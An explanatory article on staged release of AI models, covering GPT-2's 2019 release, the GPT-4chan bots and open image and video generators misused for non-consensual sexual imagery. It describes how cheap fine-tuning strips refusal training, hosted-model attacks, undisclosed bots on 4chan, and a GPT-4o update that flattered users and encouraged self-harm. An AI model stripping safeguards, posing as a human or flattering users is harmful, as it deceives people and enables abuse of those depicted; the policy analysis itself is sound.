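# Staged release of AI models and their spread to unmoderated online communities

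## How AI models are released, and what cannot be undone

Staged release is the practice of widening access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model in steps, with the developer using what it learns at each step to decide on the next. A developer might test a model in-house, lend it to a few outside researchers, sell access to it, and only later publish it for anyone to copy. The order matters because a finished model is a computer file that can be copied. The developer can change its mind about who uses the model and for what while it holds the only copy, but it loses that control once strangers have copies, including some in anonymous forums where people trade tools for making abusive images.

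### Weights, hosting and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers that it learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of them. Learning the weights takes expensive computing, but copying them is no harder than copying any other large file. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open-source", though Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code. The difference affects what outsiders can learn about a model's origins, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that the weights are what matter for who can use and alter a model.

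Most people use hosted models, which run on their provider's servers. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI's computers run the model and send back an answer. Other companies' software can reach a hosted model through an API (a programming interface). Either way, the provider keeps the weights and receives every request, so it can log or filter requests and close the accounts that send them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer or a rented one, and the developer doesn't see their requests.

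Someone who downloads a model also needs hardware that can run it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) worked out what it took in early 2025 to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight language model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At the original precision each weight takes two bytes, so the weights alone fill 810 gigabytes of memory. Holding them required at least eleven Nvidia H100 processors, which have 80 gigabytes of memory and cost about $25,000 each. Rounding every weight to one byte cut the minimum to eight processors, or about $200,000. Small models need far less hardware. An 8-billion-weight version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could run on a personal computer. Image generators can also run on modest hardware. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a study of AI-made sexual images on the forum site 4chan, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) put the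 requirement for the image model SDXL at 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. The video model Wan2.1 needed 24 gigabytes, which they judged out of reach for many users.

Whoever holds the weights can also change them. One way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, with much less data and computing than the original training needed. A company may fine-tune a model on its own documents, while someone else may use answers to requests that the developer had trained it to refuse.

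With an adapter, such changes take even less computing. The common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of extra numbers that the software combines with them when the model runs. For example, one layer's weights might form a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to W the product of two smaller tables, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), so the layer calculates with W + BA. Only the 131,072 numbers in A and B need training, less than 1% of the number in W. They fit in a small file that people can share separately from the model. For an image generator, the file might capture a drawing style or one person's face, and *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) notes that 20 training images can be enough.

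### From fully closed to fully open

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and publishing everything about it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the systems that developers announced from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access. The table shows what each level means for control of the model.

| Level of access | Who can inspect it | Who can modify it | Who can monitor its use | Who can withdraw it |
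|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Staged | More people at each step | Depends on the step | The developer, until it publishes weights | The developer, until it publishes weights |
| Hosted, through a website or app | Users see outputs only | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Hosted, through an API | Users can test outputs systematically | The developer, and users if it sells fine-tuning | The developer | The developer |
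| Downloadable | Anyone with a copy can study the weights | Anyone with a copy | Nobody centrally | Nobody |
| Fully open | Anyone can study the weights, data and code | Anyone with a copy | Nobody centrally | Nobody |

A developer can reverse a release decision while the model is available only through an API or at a more restricted level, but not once people have downloaded it. Staged release differs from the other levels because it is a path through them and can end at any of them.

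A developer can also gate a website, an API or a download, so that only people or organisations it has approved may use the model. It can partly enforce this on a hosted model by revoking accounts, but with a download it relies on every approved user not to share the model. Solaiman warned that approved users can share passwords or screens, or send the weights to a colleague, but still considered gating a useful barrier.

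*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to find a middle option between offering a model through an API and letting users download it. One method puts some of the model's layers on the user's device and keeps the rest on the developer's server. Attackers can easily reconstruct the missing layers of small models, and researchers don't fully understand how much harder this becomes as models grow. Another method encrypts the model so that it works only on inputs that the developer has also encrypted. Existing software can do this in practice for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B has.

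Developers still have reasons to publish a model's weights. Keeping models closed concentrates power in the few companies rich enough to build them, and Solaiman treats this as the main argument for access. Publication also lets outsiders check a developer's claims, and the release of R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. Users with sensitive data gain privacy and a model that no provider can alter or switch off, though this lack of control also makes a bad release permanent.

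### What publication removes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI then restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people downloaded more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues point out that if a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could not have undone the release. It could have stopped distributing the file, but existing copies would have kept working and spreading.

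Companies that host the largest open-weight models can still limit access to them after release. Few people can afford the hardware to run these models, so many users depend on the hosts. Casper and colleagues accept that ending a hosting service can make a model much less accessible. This hardly affects image generators and small language models, which people can run at home.

Some safeguards against misuse run on the host's servers and no longer apply once someone downloads the model and runs it themselves. These include identity checks on customers, limits on how much one person can generate, monitoring of requests, account bans, and filters that scan inputs and outputs. The host also cannot patch or withdraw a downloaded copy. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch it off.

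A released model's weights include the effects of any training the developer did to make it refuse requests, and of any "unlearning", a kind of training meant to erase dangerous knowledge, but users can remove both. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by an international group of researchers, cites work that reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that a model withstands fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But when other researchers attacked such models, the strongest resistance that Casper and colleagues could find was to several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Users who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes also sometimes weaken its refusals without noticing.

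Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has held up better. Researchers have reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons this way, and fine-tuning does not easily restore it. The method works less well for simple behaviours such as producing offensive text. Even in biology, a model trained this way could still answer questions on the subject when someone supplied a relevant textbook or paper.

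A licence also still applies after a model is published, but it is hard to enforce because a developer that cannot see how people use its model will rarely learn of a breach. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence forbade.

Hosted models are still vulnerable to attack. According to Bengio and colleagues, attackers who had ten tries at slipping a malicious instruction past a leading model's defences succeeded about half the time. The host's advantage is that it can then spot the attack in its logs, close the account and fix the weakness for every user at once.

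### Four routes to unintended users

In an open release, the developer itself publishes the model's weights. It chooses the date and can test the model beforehand on the assumption that someone will remove its safeguards.

A leak gives anyone who downloads the weights the same file as an open release would, but without the preparation. An approved user may pass the weights on, or someone may steal them. In 2022, Stability AI first offered a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, while withholding the weights, but Solaiman records that they leaked 12 days later.

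When someone steals or shares access to a model, the weights stay with the developer. An outsider obtains a password or an API key (the code that identifies a paying customer's software), or a legitimate user lets others in. The developer can end this access by cancelling the credentials, so the harm depends largely on how long the developer takes to notice.

Finally, people misuse models that they can access legitimately. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that users of Grok, the model hosted by Elon Musk's company xAI, generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The users did not need to steal or download the model. A host like xAI still has all the controls it would lose by publishing its model, and the outcome depends on whether it uses them.

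### What "unmoderated" means

Unmoderated communities are forums, boards and chat groups with little or no enforcement against harmful content. The term is slightly exaggerated, since 4chan, an anonymous site where users post images and text on boards devoted to particular topics, has rules and moderators. According to *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), volunteers known as janitors delete posts and recommend bans, and employees review the recommendations. The site also logs its users' IP addresses and hands them over under subpoena, so users are not anonymous to the courts.

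In practice, the janitors who enforce the rules allow nearly anything that fits a board's theme, according to *Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities* (2019). This standard protects harmful posts on boards whose theme is harmful. Cui and colleagues studied one such board, where users openly ask each other for fake sexual images of real people. On /b/, a general board, Medeiros and colleagues counted 813 threads over 165 days in 2025, about five a day, from a community devoted to making such images.

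When moderators act, they often act late. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) compared threads that vanished early from 4chan's politics board, most of them probably deleted, with threads that ran their normal course. The threads that vanished early had a median of about 20 posts, compared with 7 for the others, so many of them had already drawn an audience by the time they disappeared.

Outside pressure has changed little at 4chan. After a gunman killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, the state's attorney general investigated the platforms involved. Good Morning America reported that her office quoted a head 4chan moderator as saying that footage of such attacks is "not even against the rules". When the British regulator Ofcom again demanded that 4chan pay a £520,000 fine, the site's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News'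 *And finally… spin your wheels*.

If someone makes an abusive image with a hosted model and posts it on 4chan, the forum may do nothing, but the model's host can still close the person's account. With a downloaded model, there is no account to close, so neither the developer nor the forum stops them. Experienced users on such forums also write guides and help newcomers with the hardware and skills that open-weight models require.

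### The case for staging

Staged release relies on the developer learning enough before the irreversible step to take it more safely, or to decide against it. Early users should reveal misuse that in-house tests miss, but only if they try what later users would try. The interval should also give defenders time with a capability before it becomes available without safeguards. Solaiman thought that substantial research on social harms generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. That may be longer than the market allows, since open-weight models were widely seen in July 2026 as three to six months behind the best closed ones (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). The developer must also be able and willing to stop. A pause achieves little once the weights have leaked, or when a rival's model already offers the same capability and the release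 would add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing tools pose.

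## GPT-2 in 2019: the first staged release

OpenAI made the first prominent attempt at a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights. The company trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, collected from links that Reddit users had upvoted. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more.

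OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish the full model. The company warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such systems to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate the production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It released only a much smaller version with 124 million weights and withheld the training data and code.

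The full model was impressive for its time but unreliable. On topics common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, it produced reasonable text about half the time. It did worse on technical subjects, changed topic abruptly, and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. Anyone using it to fill a website with fake news would have had to generate several versions of each article and pick the best.

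OpenAI knew that other researchers could build their own GPT-2. It expected that withholding the full model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences. It called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. Researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated when to hold back dangerous findings, and OpenAI hoped that its experiment would inform a similar debate in AI.

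### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI gave no timetable for releasing larger versions and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it revised its position on withholding the model, MIT Technology Review reported, and adopted the term "staged release", which for GPT-2 meant publishing larger and larger versions.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the published version | Share of full size | What else OpenAI did |
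|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Withheld the full model, training data and training code |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Began sharing the two larger versions with partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Published early results and a model-sharing agreement |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Published a detector for GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

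OpenAI could not undo any of these releases, but it released the weakest model first, and nobody could turn a small version into the full one without expensive training of their own. If OpenAI had misjudged an early release, it would have lost control of a less capable model.

When deciding on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily users could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human work this took, how soon others might publish something similar, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. It concluded that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version. This was an argument from marginal risk, though OpenAI didn't use the term.

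By August, four research organisations had access to the full model. Cornell University studied how readily people believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether text from fine-tuned versions could still be detected. OpenAI also planned to observe how people used the 774-million-parameter version, and said that misuse or a partner's findings could change its plan to release the full model.

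OpenAI chose these partners itself, which is a weakness in the method. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Such a board could choose testers with a wider range of uses in mind and reassure them that they wouldn't lose access for publishing results that embarrassed the developer.

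### What OpenAI and its partners found

Cornell researchers showed people news articles written with GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles from a larger set of outputs, as someone running a disinformation campaign might, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. OpenAI said in August that such findings made it more cautious about releasing models.

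In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of text from three versions of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The averages were 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for 774 million and 6.91 for 1.5 billion. The first doubling in size added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19, and OpenAI said this small last gain made it more inclined to release the full model. The comparison was useful, and it was possible only because OpenAI had several sizes to test. But the survey measured how readers rated finished text, not how much work the larger model saved the person producing it. OpenAI had said in May that the full model was better in this respect.

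Researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of ideological writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each ideology. Automated detectors had low accuracy on this text, but they could give an expert good reason to suspect that a machine had written it. The experiment showed that extremists could adapt the model, but not that any had tried or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

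OpenAI also built a detector by training another language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. It identified text from the full model about 95% of the time. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and a detector judges 95% of each kind correctly. It will catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flags will be wrong. With 99.9% accuracy, it would flag only 990 human posts, and about one flag in eleven would be wrong.

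After nine months of work, defenders still didn't have a detector they could rely on by itself. OpenAI recommended combining its detector with human judgement and metadata (information about a post other than its text). It found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and it expected detection to become harder still. OpenAI published the detector to help researchers, while acknowledging that this would also help people trying to evade it.

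OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no cases of anyone doing it. It added that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

### Replication and other objections

In August 2019, soon after the third release, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their own model, which was the same size as the full GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no earlier experience in language modelling. The students adapted the public code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt GPT-2's training data by collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Training used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided.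 On most test sets their model predicted text about as well as the original.

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and that they had shown it wasn't. They also thought that publication would help defenders, since language models were the best available tools for detecting text from other language models. OpenAI's research partly supported this second argument, because training a detector on a larger model's output made the detector more accurate. But OpenAI thought it was still far from accurate enough for everyday use.

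The delay gave OpenAI a head start of about six months, which ended with the replication. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but on 20 August it could still say that nobody had publicly released a full-size model. After the replication, OpenAI continued to withhold its own model for more than two months, although a close substitute was online. In November, it acknowledged that other developers had released larger models since August, and said that it had kept to its plan to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release.

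Fortune (2025) recalled that some people suspected OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 mainly for publicity, and that an AI publication wrote an open letter urging the company to release the model, arguing that its importance outweighed the risks. The announcement did bring publicity, and nobody outside OpenAI can be sure of its motives. But a publicity stunt wouldn't have required the company to share the model with outside researchers for months, or to publish results showing how poorly its detector would work in practice.

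Defenders of the staged release can also argue that it was meant as practice. From the start, OpenAI had presented the decision as a case study for later, more dangerous models, and it is better to try out a procedure when a mistake would do little harm. Other developers followed OpenAI's example. In 2019 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, decided not to release a large GPT-2 model of its own. The Grover team held back its largest versions, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. These decisions probably helped lengthen the head start. According to Solaiman, staged release caused debate at the time but still had supporters in 2023.

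A rehearsal has a drawback if the developer justifies it with warnings that don't come true. Jack Clark, who helped write the February announcement, returned to the decision in an essay five years later. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) summarises Clark's view that someone can be right about a future risk and still be unlikely to predict when it will arrive. Clark saw this as a serious problem for anyone who justifies current policy with imagined future risks. But he stood by OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically.

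By 2025 OpenAI was suggesting that its concerns had been excessive. Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, another co-author of the announcement and later OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. They disagree partly about how to judge a precaution. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI had to decide how to release it in February 2019, before anyone had studied what people would do with it.

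### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned an open-weight model on extremist writing and released it to the public, though he used GPT-J rather than GPT-2. Anyone could download GPT-J from Hugging Face. Kilcher trained it on about 134.5 million posts from /pol/, 4chan's politics board, where racism and conspiracy theories are common. The posts covered three and a half years and came from a public dataset that accompanied *Raiders of the Lost Kek* and was meant to help researchers study 4chan. He named the model GPT-4chan and called it "the most horrible model on the internet". The Next Web reported that he also built the board's thread structure into the system so that the model could post like a regular user.

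At the time, OpenAI offered a more advanced model, GPT-3, only as a hosted service. According to *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022), one critic told Kilcher that he had chosen GPT-J as a workaround because OpenAI would have banned him for trying this with GPT-3. Whatever his reason, OpenAI's caution with its own models did not limit what he could do with GPT-J.

Kilcher then connected the model to bots that posted on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, counted ten bots and about 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, roughly 10% of all posts on the board in that time.

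Users quickly noticed that something was wrong but disagreed about what. They started threads to identify the poster, and some suspected a government agent or a team of people. Others suggested a bot, but sceptics replied that it didn't respond like one. The number of posts eventually convinced many users that it was a bot, according to The Gradient (2022). Mellor attributes the discovery to the bots' empty posts. Real users often post a picture with no text, and the model had learned to imitate them but couldn't attach pictures. After Kilcher withdrew the bots, users went on accusing each other of being bots.

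Andrey Kurenkov observed in The Gradient that none of the users who uncovered the bots mentioned a language model. The users noticed the bots' frequent posting and a technical fault that left some posts empty. A single bot that posted at a human pace and never left a post empty might have gone unnoticed.

Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face. He had contacted the company beforehand, but it didn't yet have a tool for restricting who could download a model. An employee later said it should probably have asked him to wait. When researchers complained, Hugging Face rushed out a first version of the tool to restrict downloads, then soon disabled access altogether. Its notice listed hate speech, spam and harassment on sites that prohibit bots as misuse of the model. Clem Delangue, the chief executive, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". By then people had downloaded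 the model more than 1,400 times, and several had put copies elsewhere and shared the links on Twitter, Reddit and other sites.

The Gradient pointed out that Kilcher could have restricted access to the model himself by asking researchers to email him for a copy, as he did with the records of his bots' posts. He gave research as a reason for publishing the model, and it could have helped people build hate-speech detectors. He also stressed that the model slightly outscored GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. Vee considers this a legitimate contribution, because a benchmark that rewards such a model must be flawed. Kurenkov was less impressed, because all the models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part, so a model could improve its score just by answering more randomly. In any case, Kilcher could have reported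 the result without releasing the weights.

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University published a letter condemning Kilcher's actions. It had 360 signatories by 5 July, including Brundage. The signatories accepted that researchers could have good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but saw no justification for secretly posting the model's output on 4chan. They also said that the field lacked shared norms for releasing language models, which OpenAI had tried to start developing three years earlier.

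Kilcher had already replied to similar criticism by calling the project a prank and saying that users of /pol/ expect both bots and offensive language. He asked critics for a concrete example of harm, or at least of a likely harm that GPT-2 or GPT-J couldn't cause just as well, and noted that he hadn't published the code for the bots. Kurenkov answered in The Gradient that a model already trained to produce hate speech saves work for anyone who wants to spread it. He compared asking for proof of harm within days to releasing a malware toolkit and calling it safe because nobody had yet reported an attack. He conceded that the bots' effect on 4chan itself might have been small.

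Vee made a different objection, that the letter assumed an "AI community" able to set rules for its members. Most signatories worked at established universities and companies. Kilcher had worked outside any institution, with no ethics board to consult. Thousands of other people could do the same with free models, data and online courses. OpenAI's example in 2019 had influenced a handful of organisations that could afford to train such models and cared what their peers thought. By 2022, fine-tuning allowed individuals who might not care about peer opinion to produce the result that had worried OpenAI.

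### What the absence of observed misuse can show

On the day OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is limited evidence of safety, because until then the public had used OpenAI's smaller versions, and had had the 774-million-weight one for only eleven weeks. In 2022, with a longer period to judge from, Kurenkov wrote in The Gradient that GPT-2 "was not ultimately used to cause harm".

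Even then, OpenAI couldn't see what people did with downloaded copies, and its detector wasn't accurate enough to reliably identify the text they generated. A large campaign might have been noticed, as Kilcher's bots were, but a spammer who used GPT-2 to reword a few hundred emails probably wouldn't have been. The evidence suggests that GPT-2 caused no obvious disaster, but it can't rule out small-scale misuse.

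Little misuse was reported, most likely because GPT-2 wasn't very useful to people who wanted to do harm. A person had to pick out its better attempts, and spammers and propagandists could already write their own text. The model was also very weak by today's standards. In May 2024, Willison noted that a programmer could train the smallest version from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20.

If GPT-2 was of little use to abusers, staging can't have prevented much harm. If the delay had been holding abusers back, one might expect reports of misuse to have surged when OpenGPT-2 appeared without any staging, or when OpenAI removed the last restriction, but they didn't. This doesn't mean later developers can skip staging. OpenAI thought people would be more likely to misuse text generators as their output became more reliable and coherent, and GPT-2's record provides no evidence about what happens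 with such improved models.

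## Open image and video generators since 2022: how developers' choices affect abuse

In 2022 image generators became able to produce photorealistic pictures from written descriptions. People soon used them to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which researchers call non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) attribute most of this abuse to a few models whose developers trained them on web data containing pornography, published the weights and added weak safeguards. They argue that developers of video generators are now repeating this pattern.

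### Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2

OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted model. The company removed sexual images from the training data, blocked requests that were explicit or named celebrities, filtered the outputs and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got some sexual images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

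Stability AI also released its generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, starting with a beta test and a hosted version. According to Solaiman, the weights soon leaked. The company published them itself in August 2022. The leak cut the staged period short, but a longer one might not have helped, because there is no report that the beta test checked for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

The public release came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter that blocked sexual images, but none of these could stop someone who had downloaded the model from misusing it. Its developers had trained it on LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images that included pornography. In December 2023 a researcher found child sexual abuse images in the dataset. LAION, the group behind the dataset, released a cleaned version in August 2024, but by then developers had trained many models on the original.

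At first, people who misused Stable Diffusion mostly made sexual images of celebrities. A month after the release, a technique called DreamBooth let users train the model to reproduce a new face from a handful of photographs, which put anyone with pictures online at risk. Volunteers also built simpler interfaces and fine-tuned the model on pornography. To assess the full risk before release, Stability AI would have had to consider what users could add to the model as well as test the model itself.

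ActiveFence, an online safety company, estimated that discussion threads about making NCII of private individuals increased by 400% between 2022 and 2023. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, though these also covered other kinds of child exploitation, such as guides to grooming. These figures don't show how much of the increase was due to Stable Diffusion.

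Better decisions at Stability AI could have prevented only part of this abuse. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes open-source face-swapping tools that date back to 2017 and nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that let people without technical skills make non-consensual intimate images within minutes. Independent programmers built many of the underlying models for this purpose, using much smaller datasets than Stability AI did. The resulting images often look fake but still harm the people they depict. Rules for large developers would not cover these tools.

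### Version 2 and its users

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on images from the same dataset as version 1 after an automated filter had removed adult content. The filter was imperfect, and *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) cites research showing that the model could still generate explicit images. Users found it much worse at this than version 1, though. Some complained on Reddit that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. One wrote that people had abandoned it because it couldn't produce sexual content.

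Kamachee and colleagues compared three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, a site where people share modified image and video models. Civitai labels sexual and other graphic material "not safe for work" (NSFW).

| Version | Release | Sexual images in the training data | NSFW models on Civitai | NSFW models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August to October 2022 | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 49 |
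| 2.x | November 2022 | Filtered | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 69 |

Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI responded to the backlash by training SDXL on sexual images again. They infer this from how people use the model, since its technical report doesn't discuss the subject.

Filtering may not explain all of the fall from 37,075 NSFW models to 186, because other kinds of models declined too. The last column implies that Civitai had about 76,000 other models based on version 1 and only about 930 based on version 2. Users had abandoned version 2 for almost every purpose. The filter may have caused this by driving away the people who make and share models, or those people may have disliked something else about version 2, such as its handling of artists' styles. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design or in users' preferences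 may have contributed. The share of models that were NSFW also fell by more than half, which is better evidence that filtering discouraged sexual uses in particular.

Users could reject version 2 because they still had version 1, which Stability AI could no longer withdraw. If the company had kept version 1 on its servers and published only version 2, some users would probably have tried harder to fine-tune the filtered model. The Civitai figures can't show how many would have succeeded.

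### Ten open-weight video generators

In October 2025, Kamachee and colleagues searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video generators that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. They found ten families of models, counting each developer's variants together.

They then explored more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most offered no way to count how often people used each model. They chose six Reddit forums, three of them for sexual content, as well as Civitai and a site that archives Civitai models. They searched each one for the names of the ten models and counted the results. For each model, they divided its share of the NSFW results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means that the model was relatively more prominent in sexual content. On Reddit, for example, Alibaba's Wan 2.x had 40.08% of the results in the sexual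 forums and 15.79% in the general ones, a ratio of 2.54.

They also read the developers' technical reports for any mention of safeguards against NCII and wrote to all ten developers. Only CogVideoX's developer replied, and it gave no details of its methods.

| Model | Ratio on Reddit | Ratio for models on Civitai and the archive | Ratio for videos on Civitai | Filtering of sexual training data | Tests for sexual capabilities | Licence mentions NCII |
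|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | One sentence | No mention | No |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data | No mention | No mention | Yes |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | No mention | No mention | Yes |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | No mention | No mention | No |
| SeedVR2 | 0.00 | 0.82 | No data | No mention | No mention | No |
| CogVideoX | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 | Yes, by email | Yes, by email | No |
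| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 0.30 | 0.71 | No data | No mention | No mention | Yes |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 0.46 | No data | No data | No mention | No mention | Yes |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | No data | No mention | Yes | Yes |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No data | No mention | No mention | No |

None of the ten developers mentioned staged deployment or training after the main run to suppress sexual content. None said it had tested what its model could do after being fine-tuned for abuse, although fine-tuned versions account for much of the misuse. Five licences prohibited NCII. Kamachee and colleagues single out four models for disproportionate sexual use, and the five licences include those of two of them, Stable Video Diffusion and HunyuanVideo. The other two models are Wan and LTX-Video.

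The evidence for that list of four is limited. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each had a ratio above 1 on only one of the three measures, and LTX-Video hardly appeared in Reddit's sexual forums. Some of the search terms, such as "Cosmos" and "mochi", are also ordinary words, which could have inflated the counts in general art forums. The study also used sexual content of all kinds as a stand-in for NCII, because searching for NCII itself would have raised legal and ethical problems. Its measures therefore can't distinguish a model popular for sexual videos of invented adults from one popular for abusing real people.

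Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers "foreseeably contribute" to avoidable harm if they publish a capable video generator without effective data filtering or later safeguards. Evidence from the ten models alone can't establish that safeguards reduced misuse. Wan was the most prominent model in sexual content on Civitai, even though Alibaba reported filtering its data. People rarely used Mochi 1 for this purpose, although its developer reported no safeguards. Wan also accounted for more than 90% of the other videos counted on Civitai, so most people may simply have preferred it. Several of the less misused models have specialised purposes, such as restoring damaged or low-quality video (SeedVR2) or robotics and similar uses (Cosmos).

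Finding no reported precautions also doesn't prove that a developer took none. Kamachee and colleagues read only English-language reports, and several of the developers are based outside English-speaking countries. No developer reported staging its release, so the study can't compare staged releases with others. Its case for developers' responsibility rests more on the history of Stable Diffusion and on experiments with safeguards than on the video data.

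The researchers also checked Grok, a hosted model that xAI deliberately allows to make sexual videos. Its ratio on Reddit was 0.58 in November 2025. The next month, users began a wave of abuse that reached 7,751 sexualised images an hour, so a low ratio did not mean a model was safe.

### Requests for adapters on Civitai

People who want a model to depict something new can get someone else to train it. From October 2023, Civitai let users post "bounties", offering a reward to whoever best fulfilled a request. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties posted up to 30 January 2025.

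About 62% of the bounties asked for LoRA adapters and another 30% for images. Ghosh and colleagues classed 48% of the bounties as NSFW, based on Civitai's ratings of the example images and on the text of the requests. That share grew, passing half of each week's requests by September 2024. Rewards for NSFW requests averaged only $6, though some users discussed extra payments that the data don't include.

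The researchers identified 323 requests for deepfakes, or images of real people, which was 7% of the total. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Actors were by far the largest group of targets, followed by influencers, sex workers, artists and models. In four cases the requester claimed the images were of themselves or their spouse, which nobody could verify.

Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly NSFW. The other 299 could still lead to harm, because an adapter that reproduces someone's face can later help generate sexual images of them. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research that found nearly 35,000 deepfake models available for public download, many of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022, and about 96% of the models depicted women.

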